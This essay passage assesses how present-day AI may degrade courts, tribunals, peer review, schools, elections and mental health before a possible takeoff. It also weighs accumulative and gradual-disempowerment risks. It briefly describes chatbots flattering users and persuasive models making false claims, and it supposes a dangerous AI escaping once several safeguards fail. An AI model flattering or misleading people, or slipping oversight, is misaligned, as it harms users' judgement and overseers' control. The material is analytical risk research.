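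In his view, the slower harm comes from how organisations will make AI dependable. They can narrow what an agent may do and rebuild the surrounding jobs, forms and rules to suit it. He fears that some of these handovers will be hard to reverse and counts them as an accumulative risk. For example, a benefits office might redesign its forms so that software can read them and stop training staff to assess unusual cases, while an official still signs every letter. Nobody would be left who could do the job without the software, even though no system had seized control.

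Skorburg's argument also has to be consistent. He cites Pan and colleagues' survey of deployed agents, in which nearly half took fewer than five steps before a person intervened. If organisations supervise agents this closely, they will also be slow to hand over anything important. Skorburg can answer that takeover needs reliability all at once, while a benefits office can hand over one small part of its work each year. That is plausible, but the harm from such a gradual handover would also be slow, so people would have more time to notice it and change course.

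### How long the gap might last

The most thorough evidence on reliability comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues. They tested 15 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests included 165 general tasks, such as browsing the web and handling files, and 26 simulated requests to an airline's customer service. Each model tried every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random.

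Overall reliability improved only slightly in those 24 months, although the models became much more accurate. It rose moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks. Models still worked well when a tool failed, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. The larger models were often no more consistent than the smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

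Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score can fall when a model improves. They took a model's success rate on each task, *p*, calculated (2*p* − 1)² and averaged the results over all tasks. A model that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. The score is 0 at a 50% success rate, 0.36 at 80% and 0.96 at 99%. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore drops from 1 to 0 on that task. Some of the disappointing trend may come from models starting to solve hard tasks some of the time. Consistency must also rise towards 1 as accuracy gets close to 100%.

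Other measures improved more. Recent models were noticeably better at estimating their own chance of success and broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity. Wrong charges and refunds remained their most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that companies trained for these improvements. If so, companies could also train for consistency, and they have a strong commercial reason to. The researchers acknowledge using only two sets of tasks, with one setup for each. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

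Skorburg himself raises the objection that AI's unreliability is temporary. Seven years ago the best models could barely write a coherent paragraph. In the table, a model that improves from 80% to 95% on single tries almost doubles its chance of succeeding four times in a row, so the protection that unreliability provides could disappear quickly. Skorburg accepts that the gap will close eventually, but doesn't claim to know when.

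If timelines are short, AI will not stay unreliable for long, because AI that matched top humans at nearly all cognitive work would also have to match them at noticing mistakes, asking for missing information and giving consistent answers. Evidence that current AI is unreliable is therefore a reason to doubt that such AI will arrive in three years. For someone who expects it by then anyway, the evidence is no reason to think takeover will be difficult once it arrives. Until then, scammers can keep using unreliable AI.

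## Whether social systems could degrade before takeoff

The friend who wants the engineer to fight fraud is afraid that fraud will wear down public trust before more powerful AI arrives. If takeoff is three years away, that damage would have to build up quickly in courts, schools and elections, which usually change slowly.

### A test for degradation

A social system degrades when it does its job measurably worse than before. A court degrades if it decides more slowly, makes more mistakes or turns away more people with good claims. An election degrades if voters vote with less accurate beliefs about the candidates. Anyone who claims a system has degraded needs to name its job, choose a measure and find figures from before AI arrived.

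Many harmful uses of AI don't degrade a social system. If scammers use cloned voices to steal a thousand families' savings, those families are seriously harmed, but banks may still move everyone else's money as well as before. If the banks then replace telephone banking with an app, banking has changed, perhaps for the better. Banking has degraded if banks start blocking so many legitimate transfers that people regularly lose the houses they are trying to buy.

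A single measure can mislead. For example, an overloaded office can keep waiting times short by charging a fee that poor applicants can't pay. Systems also get worse for reasons unrelated to AI. *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (2026) describes institutions that were already weakening before they encountered AI. If that is right, comparing 2020 with 2026 would overstate AI's effect.

### When writing is cheap and checking is slow

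In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld temporarily stopped accepting submissions because people using chatbots to write stories had driven the number to about five times the usual. Editors had to read each story, even though a chatbot could write one in seconds.

Public offices face the same problem. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of winning £500 by challenging a tax valuation, an expected gain of £50. They won't spend an evening they value at £80 writing the challenge, but they will write it if a chatbot cuts the work to ten minutes. The official who has to answer the challenge saves no time.

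*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) calls such a surge "flooding" when it substantially strains the service. Flooding can consist of more requests or longer ones. Fees and limits on the number of requests discourage extra requests but do little about a single letter thousands of pages long.

Even a modest surge in cases can do lasting damage in an office with little spare capacity. Suppose a tribunal receives 100 cases a month and can decide 105. If AI raises the number of cases by 20%, the backlog grows by 15 a month and reaches 360 after two years. If the surge then ends, the tribunal can clear only 5 backlogged cases a month, so clearing the backlog takes six years.

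Busy readers used to take a careful, well-organised letter as a sign that its author had a serious case, and they also lose that sign when AI makes such letters easy to write. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) goes further, arguing that people can now get competent-looking judgment from AI with almost no effort, so courts, journals and licensing bodies have to compete with it. This is an opinion piece, and the loss of legitimacy it predicts is much harder to measure than a backlog.

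### Courts and public offices

The best data come from American federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For about twenty years, people without a lawyer accounted for around 11% of cases. In the 2025 fiscal year their share reached 16.8%, and they brought 41,490 cases, up from an earlier average of 23,210 a year. Almost all of the growth came from plaintiffs, who choose to go to court, rather than defendants. It was concentrated in fields such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing the complaint, and was nearly absent from patent and securities cases.

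The courts also had more to read in each case. Shah and Levy counted docket entries (motions, responses and orders) during the first 180 days of a case. By mid-2025 the total from people without lawyers was 158% above its earlier average, and entries in the average case rose from 16.9 to 23.3. Lawyers were filing more too. Entries rose from 18.2 to 22.5 in cases where both sides had a lawyer or the litigant had hired one, so each side may be giving the other more to answer.

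The courts had not degraded by the most obvious measure, though, which is speed. Recent cases can look fast because the slow ones haven't finished yet, so Shah and Levy compared only cases that had had at least 180 days to finish. The share that finished within that time was about the same as before the pandemic. Judges dismissed 63% of the finished cases, up from 60%, and settlements rose from 20% to 23%. The courts were closing about twice as many of these cases per quarter as before, at about the same speed. They may have had spare capacity, or judges may have been giving each document less attention, and nobody has measured whether their decisions got worse.

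A second study suggests that complaints drafted with AI fare worse than others, which the averages don't show. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints that people had written without a lawyer or a standard court form. After allowing for false alarms, about 14% of those filed since ChatGPT's release had them. The flagged complaints cited more legal authorities, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. The two studies are compatible, because if 14% of complaints are 7.5 percentage points more likely to be dismissed, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point.

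Neither study can show that AI caused the surge, because everyone got access to ChatGPT at once, leaving no comparison group. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers two other explanations. Household debt had been rising since 2021, and people who can't pay their credit card bills can't afford a lawyer. In 2025 the Trump administration also severely weakened the agencies that had sued on behalf of consumers and victims of discrimination, so those people had to sue for themselves. These explanations would also account for growth in consumer and civil rights cases, so the concentration of the surge in those areas is weaker evidence for AI than it looks.

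The text of the complaints should help settle this, because economic hardship doesn't make people write like a chatbot. Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI detector on 1,600 complaints, including some by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The Georgetown article objects that no one had benchmarked the detector on legal text, but the 800 older complaints are a fair test of how often it raises false alarms. It is less certain how many AI-written complaints the detector misses. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers' own method, which they calibrated on filings with invented citations, found signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined. Many people clearly use AI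 to sue, but we don't know how many of them would not have sued without it.

Signs of real degradation are easier to find in Britain. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) compares April to June 2026 with the same months of 2025:

| Tribunal | New cases | Cases closed | Cases still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment (single claims) | 14,000 (up 28%) | 6,100 (down 6%) | 70,000 (up 51%) |
| Benefits | 46,000 (up 55%) | 31,000 (up 9%) | 129,000 (up 63%) |
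| Immigration and asylum | 22,000 (down 21%) | 17,000 (up 30%) | 156,000 (up 48%) |

Employment and benefits tribunals are doing their job measurably worse. At 6,100 cases a quarter, the employment tribunals would need almost three years to close the cases they already have. *Drowning in slop* (Freedman, 2026) similarly reports that they are now listing hearings for 2029. The average benefits appeal took 37 weeks, three weeks longer than a year earlier.

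AI is probably responsible for only part of this. The employment backlog grew by about 7,900 claims in the quarter. If new claims had stayed at the previous year's level of roughly 10,900, the backlog would still have grown by about 4,800. Some of the previous year's claims might not have been filed without AI, but the tribunals were also closing fewer cases than before. The benefits backlog had reached 125,000 in early 2018, long before ChatGPT. Immigration appeals took 13 weeks longer than a year earlier even though fewer people were appealing.

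Schmitz and colleagues looked for flooding more widely. They started with 2,288 government services in twelve countries and kept 84 cases in which officials or a reputable outside source had attributed a surge to AI. Some German social courts, for example, largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. The method finds only surges that someone has noticed and explained, so it can't show how common or how large the effect is. The damage so far has been moderate, mostly overworked staff and requests for bigger budgets.

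### Scientific publishing

Journals and conferences depend on unpaid experts to decide which papers deserve attention, and researchers now submit papers much faster than before. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports an estimate that submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, grew by 25% a year before ChatGPT and by 59% a year afterwards. That shortens the time they take to double from about three years to eighteen months. Artificial intelligence also became a much more popular subject in those years, which would have raised submissions to ICLR anyway.

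A cleaner example comes from NHANES, an American health survey. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) cites a study of papers that used the survey to link a single factor, such as one nutrient, to a disease. These papers had appeared at a steady rate for nearly a decade, but the rate rose about 47-fold around the time chatbots became widely available. Hundreds of them examined the same pairs of factors and diseases as other papers, and this redundancy increased seventeen-fold between 2022 and 2024. Each redundant paper took up reviewers' time and probably taught readers very little.

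Researchers dispute whether peer review now does its job worse. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* reports that, in a sample of 18,787 ICLR submissions, acceptance had become a weaker predictor of later citations. Picking out important papers is one of the conference's main jobs, so this comes close to meeting the test for degradation. But citations are a noisy measure, especially for recent papers in a crowded field. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) measured the reviews themselves in six ways and found no consistent fall in median quality at computer science conferences, contrary to what many researchers believe.

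Both findings could be true, because a review can look thorough without being useful, and because a median can stay the same while the worst fifth of reviews gets worse. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) notes that a detection company flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes an analysis of more than 125,000 paper-review pairs, in which reviews written wholly by AI gave scores too similar to separate good papers from bad ones.

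Much of the strain is older than chatbots. Scientific publishing grew by about 47% between 2016 and 2022, according to *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* (2026). The best causal study in this area, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), found a benefit from using AI. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had an AI system comment on a random selection of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, pointing out vague or mistaken remarks. Of the reviewers who got comments, 27% revised their reviews, and judges who didn't know which version was which found the revised ones more informative.

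### Small effects that add up

AI could also damage a society without overloading any office. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) imagines someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, and a safety tester who read any one of them would find nothing wrong. But over many conversations the chatbot keeps endorsing the same account, and the person finds it harder to consider any other. The paper calls the tendency to overlook such harms "trajectory neglect".

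Li and colleagues draw on studies of social media users. In one, users who won approval for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later. In another, some teenagers felt better when they used social media, some felt worse, and the rest felt little or no different. An average would have hidden these differences. Li and colleagues suspect that chatbots could strengthen this kind of feedback. A social media feed mostly chooses among existing posts, while a chatbot can write a new answer to the user's latest objection. It may also remember what someone said about their marriage and use it when they ask about their job.

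They call this a guide to what researchers should measure, since nobody has shown that chatbots have the same effects. The comparison is weakest where social media's effects depend on an audience. The users in the outrage study were responding to other people's approval, and everyone in their network could see and copy their posts. A flattering conversation with a chatbot has no audience, so it can't spread in that way. But a popular model could still give millions of people the same bad advice.

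Researchers also disagree about how much social media has harmed society as a whole. In a study of the 2020 American election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts for either six weeks or one. The longer break had little or no effect on political polarisation. It left Facebook users knowing less about the news, although they may also have believed less misinformation. The study can't rule out wider harm, because people who leave Facebook for six weeks still live among people who use it. Since researchers still dispute the effects of social media after two decades, they are unlikely to settle the effects of chatbots within three years.

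### Chatbots and mental health

The evidence here is mostly about individuals. In a trial that Li and colleagues describe, Fang and colleagues assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. The updated report found that these assignments had no significant effects. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more tended to fare worse, but this may be because lonely people talked to it more. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial couldn't show whether they would have been better off without one.

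Ibrahim and colleagues found a clearer effect in a three-week study, also cited by Li and colleagues. People who repeatedly talked to a chatbot that flattered them became less satisfied with their dealings with other people. Three weeks is too short to tell whether the effect lasts, but if it did and happened to millions of people, it could weaken the families and friendships that most people rely on when they are in trouble.

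Other studies have found benefits. In one that Li and colleagues also cite, AI companions reduced loneliness, at least for a while. In a 2025 trial with 210 adults, Heinz and colleagues tested a therapy chatbot called Therabot. Participants with depression who used it reported that their symptoms fell by about half on average, a much larger improvement than people on the waiting list reported. Staff monitored those conversations, unlike most people's conversations with ChatGPT.

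OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. The figure indicates how many people in danger talk to a chatbot, but it doesn't measure whether doing so makes them more or less likely to die. To show that AI had degraded a country's mental health, researchers would need to find a rise in rates of suicide, depression or isolation and separate AI's effect from other causes.

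### Schools

Schools have two jobs that AI could affect differently: they teach students, and they certify what students know.

The best-known experiment on teaching, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), gave nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school mathematics practice with an ordinary chatbot, a version that gave hints instead of answers, or no AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those who practiced without AI, but scored 17% lower than them on a later exam without AI. The version that gave hints improved practice performance by 127% and left exam results about the same as practicing with no AI.

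That is strong evidence about a few lessons in one school. A Stanford review of 1,686 papers, covered in Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (November 2026), found that only 52 of them, about 3%, could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

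No study of this kind can show that a whole generation is learning less. Mathematics scores in rich countries fell by a record 15 points between the 2018 and 2022 rounds of PISA, an international test of fifteen-year-olds. The 2022 round finished before ChatGPT came out, so a further fall would not by itself be evidence that AI harms learning.

Certification can degrade much faster. Freedman points out that most British universities had moved towards coursework just before chatbots made cheating on it far easier. If a chatbot can write a good essay, employers can infer less about a student from a high mark, even if the student learned as much as ever.

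### Elections and public information

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 American midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (November 2026). That ratio implies they spent at most about $62,000 in 2024, and this low starting point is the main reason the ratio is so large. Some of the ads included deceptive fakes, while others used AI only to replace stock footage. The spending figures don't measure what voters believed afterwards.

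AI can change political opinions in experiments. Before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to chat with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. These effects are larger than video advertisements usually achieve.

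These participants had agreed to talk to the model, but few voters would agree to talk to a campaign's chatbot. Suppose 2% of voters had such a conversation and 4% of those changed their vote, which is a generous reading of the American result. That would change 0.08% of votes, enough to matter only in an extremely close election.

People can change their minds for good reasons, so persuasion isn't necessarily degradation either. The models in these experiments persuaded people mostly by making factual claims, some of which were false. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. If millions of people came to rely on such models for political information, voters' beliefs could become less accurate.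 But as mentioned earlier, short conversations with GPT-4 made people less confident in conspiracy theories.

No study has yet shown that AI has made a whole electorate less well informed. One *AI 2027* author, who expects far more from AI than most people do, has said that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared.

### What could happen in two, five or ten years

Damage counts here only if it happens before takeoff. The estimates below are rough judgements based on this evidence, and they assume that AI keeps spreading and that takeoff hasn't happened yet.

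| System | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Quickest remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts and public offices | Likely where there is little spare capacity, as in British tribunals | Likely to spread unless budgets or rules change | Depends on whether governments redesign services | Fees and filing limits, within months |
| Scientific publishing | Plausible at fast-growing conferences | Plausible in many fields | Depends on whether AI becomes a good reviewer | New submission rules, within a year |
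| Mental health | Serious harm to some people, but no visible national change | Possible | Plausible, in either direction | Changes to the chatbot, within days |
| Schools | Likely for grades, unlikely for knowledge | Plausible for students who used AI throughout secondary school | Plausible for a whole generation | Supervised exams, within a school year |
| Elections | Possible in a close race, but hard to detect | Plausible if people get most of their news from chatbots | Plausible, in either direction | Labelling rules, before the next election |

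On the engineer's three-year timeline, the problems in the first column matter most, and these are mainly backlogs and worthless grades. Both are real, but neither is close to a collapse. Someone who expects takeoff in ten years has much more reason to worry about slower damage to knowledge and trust.

Changes also show up late in the data. In American courts, the sharp rise in docket entries began only in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. So several of the systems in the table could be getting worse now without anyone being able to prove it before takeoff.

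Some scholars expect damage to speed up once it starts. Hartzog and Silbey, two law professors, argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) that AI erodes expertise, cuts decision-making short and isolates people from one another, which would harm universities, courts and the press even if everyone used it as intended. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how this could reinforce itself. An office automates its decisions and defends them against complaints, citizens stop complaining, and officials then hear even less about their mistakes. Both works explain how institutions could fail, but neither measures whether they are failing. A court halted one of the second paper's examples, the Dutch welfare-fraud system SyRI, in 2020 after citizens' groups sued, so people did manage to correct that mistake.

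Schmitz and colleagues found that institutions adjusted more often than they collapsed. Governments had responded in 56% of the 84 cases, for example by trying out AI tools to sort public comments or detect fake medical certificates. Japanese officials blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation, and Australia considered bringing back fees for government document requests. Earlier surges suggest that such measures will usually be enough to keep an office running.

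Courts are adapting too, though not always successfully. In November 2026 a Florida appeals court barred a disbarred lawyer from filing his own papers in his case after he allegedly "flooded" a lower court with them (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). Penalties for invented citations have been less effective. A researcher has counted more than 1,200 cases worldwide in which courts penalised people for AI-generated errors, and the rate was still rising (OPB, 2026, *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*). Judges could use AI to read faster, and over 60% of American federal judges have tried it (Saxena, 2026, *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*). But current guidance prohibits them from using it to draft opinions, and only Congress can create more permanent federal judgeships.

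The two largest American school districts announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. These rules can't stop a student from using a chatbot at home, so supervised exams would do more to protect grades. AI companies can act fastest. When an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI noticed the problem because the flattery was blatant and users complained. A company is less likely to notice the gradual flattery that worries Li and colleagues.

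The quickest remedies, such as fees, in-person appointments and identity checks, often deter people who are poor, disabled or bad with computers as well as fraudsters and frivolous claimants. Schmitz and colleagues think governments may fall back on such barriers because better ones, such as redesigned forms and a secure digital identity, take years to build. Judged by its waiting times, an office that did this would look as efficient as it was in 2022, but fewer of the people it exists to help would get past the barriers.

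Banks face a similar choice with voice-cloning fraud. They could stop most of it within months by delaying every large transfer and refusing to do business by phone, but this would hurt customers who can't use an app. If the engineer took the job, she could spend those three years building checks that honest customers can pass.

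## Whether a weakened society makes takeoff more dangerous

The engineer's checks might protect some families' savings for three years. If they did nothing else, the benefit would be small compared with the danger of a takeover, and shorter timelines would make it smaller. But fraud and other present harms may also leave a country less able to cope with takeoff, meaning a very fast rise in AI capability. If so, reducing those harms would make takeoff safer, and short timelines could make the work more urgent, because a country can't repair much in three years.

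### Present AI as a risk factor

Toby Ord calls something an existential risk factor if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, without necessarily being one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive such a war, but the war could lead the countries involved to build and use weapons that humanity might not survive.

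Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argued that AI that already existed could be a risk factor too. They wrote before ChatGPT came out, so their examples are mostly social media feeds, surveillance and hacking. In one scenario, feeds that reward anger polarise voters, their representatives refuse to compromise, and the legislature can't pass laws on any large danger, including AI. In another, false stories about vaccines make the public less willing to cooperate in the next pandemic. Surveillance could also help a repressive government stay in power permanently, which would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition even if nobody died.

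Rivalry between states worried them most, because it worsened five of the six sources of existential risk they considered. It is also the most direct route they describe to a misaligned AGI. Governments or companies that fear losing a race have a reason to skimp on safety, and they may still be doing so when they build AGI.

Bank fraud fits this argument only loosely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think weak computer security matters on this scale only through its effect on relations between states. By that standard, stopping a foreign government from breaking into a power company would matter much more than stopping a gang from emptying savings accounts.

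Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits, so their diagram of causes can't show whether AI weakens society overall. Forethought weakly expects wider use of AI before takeoff to do more good than harm, so it would presumably treat some of the effects in the diagram as helpful rather than harmful. The diagram also doesn't show how large the effects are. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen thought numerical estimates would be useful but "both challenging and speculative".

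### How small harms could end in collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) drew the distinction between decisive and accumulative risk, which Skorburg applied to handovers that organisations can't reverse. In her decisive case, one superintelligence gains computing power, uses it to gain factories and energy, and becomes harder to stop with every step. In the accumulative case, damage from many ordinary AI systems spreads and combines until an event that people could once have survived causes a lasting collapse.

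Her illustration is a "perfect storm" in 2040. By then, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hijack household devices, small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and constant surveillance discourages people from speaking out. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. The economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then the crisis begins:

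1. Attackers use AI to shut down power grids on three continents.
2. Billions of people lose electricity, and financial markets that AI had already made unstable collapse.
3. People riot, and the distrust left by years of disinformation gets in the way of restoring order.
4. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more mistakes, because conditions keep changing.
5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response.
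6. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and recovery may become impossible.

The attack on the grids does so much damage, even without a superintelligence, because everything that would normally contain it has already weakened. Suppose such an attack leads to lasting collapse only if engineers fail to restore power, governments fail to keep order and other countries fail to send help. If each of these fails independently 10% of the time, the chance of collapse is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the chance of each failure rises to 30%, the chance of collapse rises to 2.7%, 27 times as high. If a shared loss of trust makes all three fail together, it could be as high as 30%.

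The same arithmetic would apply to a dangerous AI system that could escape only if the company's own checks, a regulator and an emergency team all failed. Moderate damage to several safeguards can therefore matter much more than people would expect from examining each safeguard separately.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Covid shows that a crisis can spread very fast. But the world recovered, so Covid is much weaker evidence that a collapse could be irreversible, and only an irreversible collapse would be existential.

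The date of Kasirzadeh's scenario is also a problem for anyone with short timelines. Her argument doesn't depend on the blackout happening in 2040, but a person who expects superintelligence in 2029 would expect it to arrive eleven years before then.

### Losing influence step by step

People could also lose control of their society while it still functions and keeps them well fed. Jan Kulveit and five colleagues gave the best-known account of this in 2025, and presented it to machine-learning researchers under the title *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that institutions serve people fairly well partly because institutions need people, and that this need disappears as AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute.

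In the economy, companies replace workers with AI, and later the managers who decide what to produce. People then have less income and less say in what the economy is for. In culture, AI systems produce more and more of the stories, arguments and companionship, and the ones that spread may be those that best exploit human weaknesses. In the state, AI takes over administration. A government that can fund itself by taxing AI companies and police the streets with machines has less reason to listen to individual taxpayers and soldiers. Some oil-rich states, which are funded by exports rather than taxes, are a partial precedent.

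Losses in one area cause losses in the others. Companies with more economic power can influence laws and public opinion, and changes in public opinion affect what people buy and vote for. This can happen without AI seeking power or anyone planning it.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how an institution might end up like the benefits office mentioned earlier, where nobody can do the job without the software. Officials conclude that human deliberation is slow and expensive, so they delegate more and more decisions to AI, until people have lost the skills they would need to object.

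Gradual disempowerment is compatible with short timelines, but most of it would then happen after takeoff had begun. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, compares "gradual" here to "slow" in "slow takeoff", since both processes are gradual only in comparison with the standard story of sudden catastrophe. If AI could do almost every job by 2029, companies and governments might replace people over the following few years.

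*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers a rough guess that outcomes of this kind are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It also argues that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI is aligned, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and raises the question of why people couldn't deal with the problems as they appear. Other critics suggest that if human shareholders still own the AI companies, the result would probably be rule by rich people rather than by nobody. That would be little comfort to everyone else, but ownership and tax laws could do more about it than AI research could.

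*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that losing influence is existential only if people also have no realistic way of ever getting it back. Suppose AI systems decide who gets a mortgage, a hospital bed or a prison sentence, but voters can still take back those decisions. These people have given up a great deal of control, perhaps foolishly, but they have not suffered an existential catastrophe.

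### Making a catastrophe likelier, or being one

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mostly argue that social damage makes a takeover or some other catastrophe more likely, while Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. mostly argue that the damage can itself become the catastrophe. The two claims are compatible, and one of Kulveit's co-authors has said that much of their own interest in gradual disempowerment comes from thinking that it makes takeover more likely.

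Short timelines affect the two claims in opposite ways. The first claim only requires the damage to be present when takeoff begins. A three-year rise in distrust might be enough to spoil one crucial decision, even if trust would have recovered by 2035. The second claim usually requires damage to build up over time until it is irreversible, and a takeover in 2029 would interrupt that process. A friend who accepts the engineer's three-year forecast and still wants her to fight fraud should therefore rely on the first claim.

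The claims also need different evidence. For the first, a backlog at a British tribunal would matter if it made the government worse at handling advanced AI, for example by taking up money and attention that officials would otherwise use to prepare for it. Even then, the effect might be very small. The second requires evidence that people can't repair the damage, and the backlog is not nearly enough to show that.

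### Institutions that were already weak

Institutions and human influence may have weakened long before people began delegating to AI, and this may be why dependence on AI takes hold so easily. Kulveit and colleagues instead start with institutions that are reasonably good at giving people what they want, and in Sahoo's account, human abilities decline after people delegate to AI.

Most of the evidence for this is American. In an international survey of adult skills, the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Schoolchildren's progress also began to decline well before Covid. In 1987 the government dropped its rule that broadcasters must cover public issues fairly, and openly partisan news became much more profitable. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found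 that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost.

This evidence suggests a general decline but doesn't establish one. Literacy is only a rough measure of whether people can govern themselves. Gilens and Page's data cover two decades of American politics, ending in 2002, and politics there may have worked the same way before then. We can infer little about Denmark or Japan from any of this evidence.

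If the argument is right, though, it affects the value of the engineer's work. Removing the harm done by AI would not restore a healthy society, because much of the weakness has other causes. The best preparation for takeoff might then be better schools or fairer elections, which take more than three years to achieve.

On the other hand, further damage would be more dangerous in a society that was already weak. In the example with three safeguards, raising each one's failure rate from 10% to 20% adds 0.7 percentage points to the risk of collapse. Raising each from 30% to 40% adds 3.7 points, about five times as much.

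### People who fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe societies that slide towards disaster with little resistance, and that the feedback loops they describe all make matters worse. People who lose their livelihoods or freedom have often organised, and their resistance can slow a technology down or change how others use it.

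The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike, partly to win limits on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that AI now threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. People whose incomes depend on the AI industry could form an opposing bloc to defend it.

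The outcome would also differ from place to place. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party has more control over companies and public debate. A single worldwide slide into disempowerment therefore looks less likely than several different paths, some of which might be reversed.

People's beliefs about AI matter as well as its actual effects. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may turn against it even when a bad business decision caused them.

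Jedlička's critique is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh and to Kulveit and colleagues. Kasirzadeh's chart of accumulative risk zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and she asks how anyone could tell when corrective feedback is about to stop working. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but expect security forces equipped with AI to suppress it. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen whoever put it down. So the critique gives good reason to expect more conflict than these scenarios contain, but much less reason to expect the resisters to win.

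### The social singularity

People often use "technological singularity" for the point at which AI overtakes humans and progress becomes explosive. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an upheaval caused by people expecting that point. The reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, which rules out ordinary protests and slow regulation. It can happen long before the technology arrives, or even if it never does.

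Belief in short AI timelines could damage society even if the timelines turned out to be wrong. Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists is a small example. If medical schools had followed it, hospitals would now be short of radiologists. The harm could be much greater if young people gave up on long training, investors abandoned whole industries, or a government attacked a rival's data centres because it believed superintelligence was months away.

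If enough voters became convinced that superintelligence was near and dangerous, their governments might stop companies from building it.

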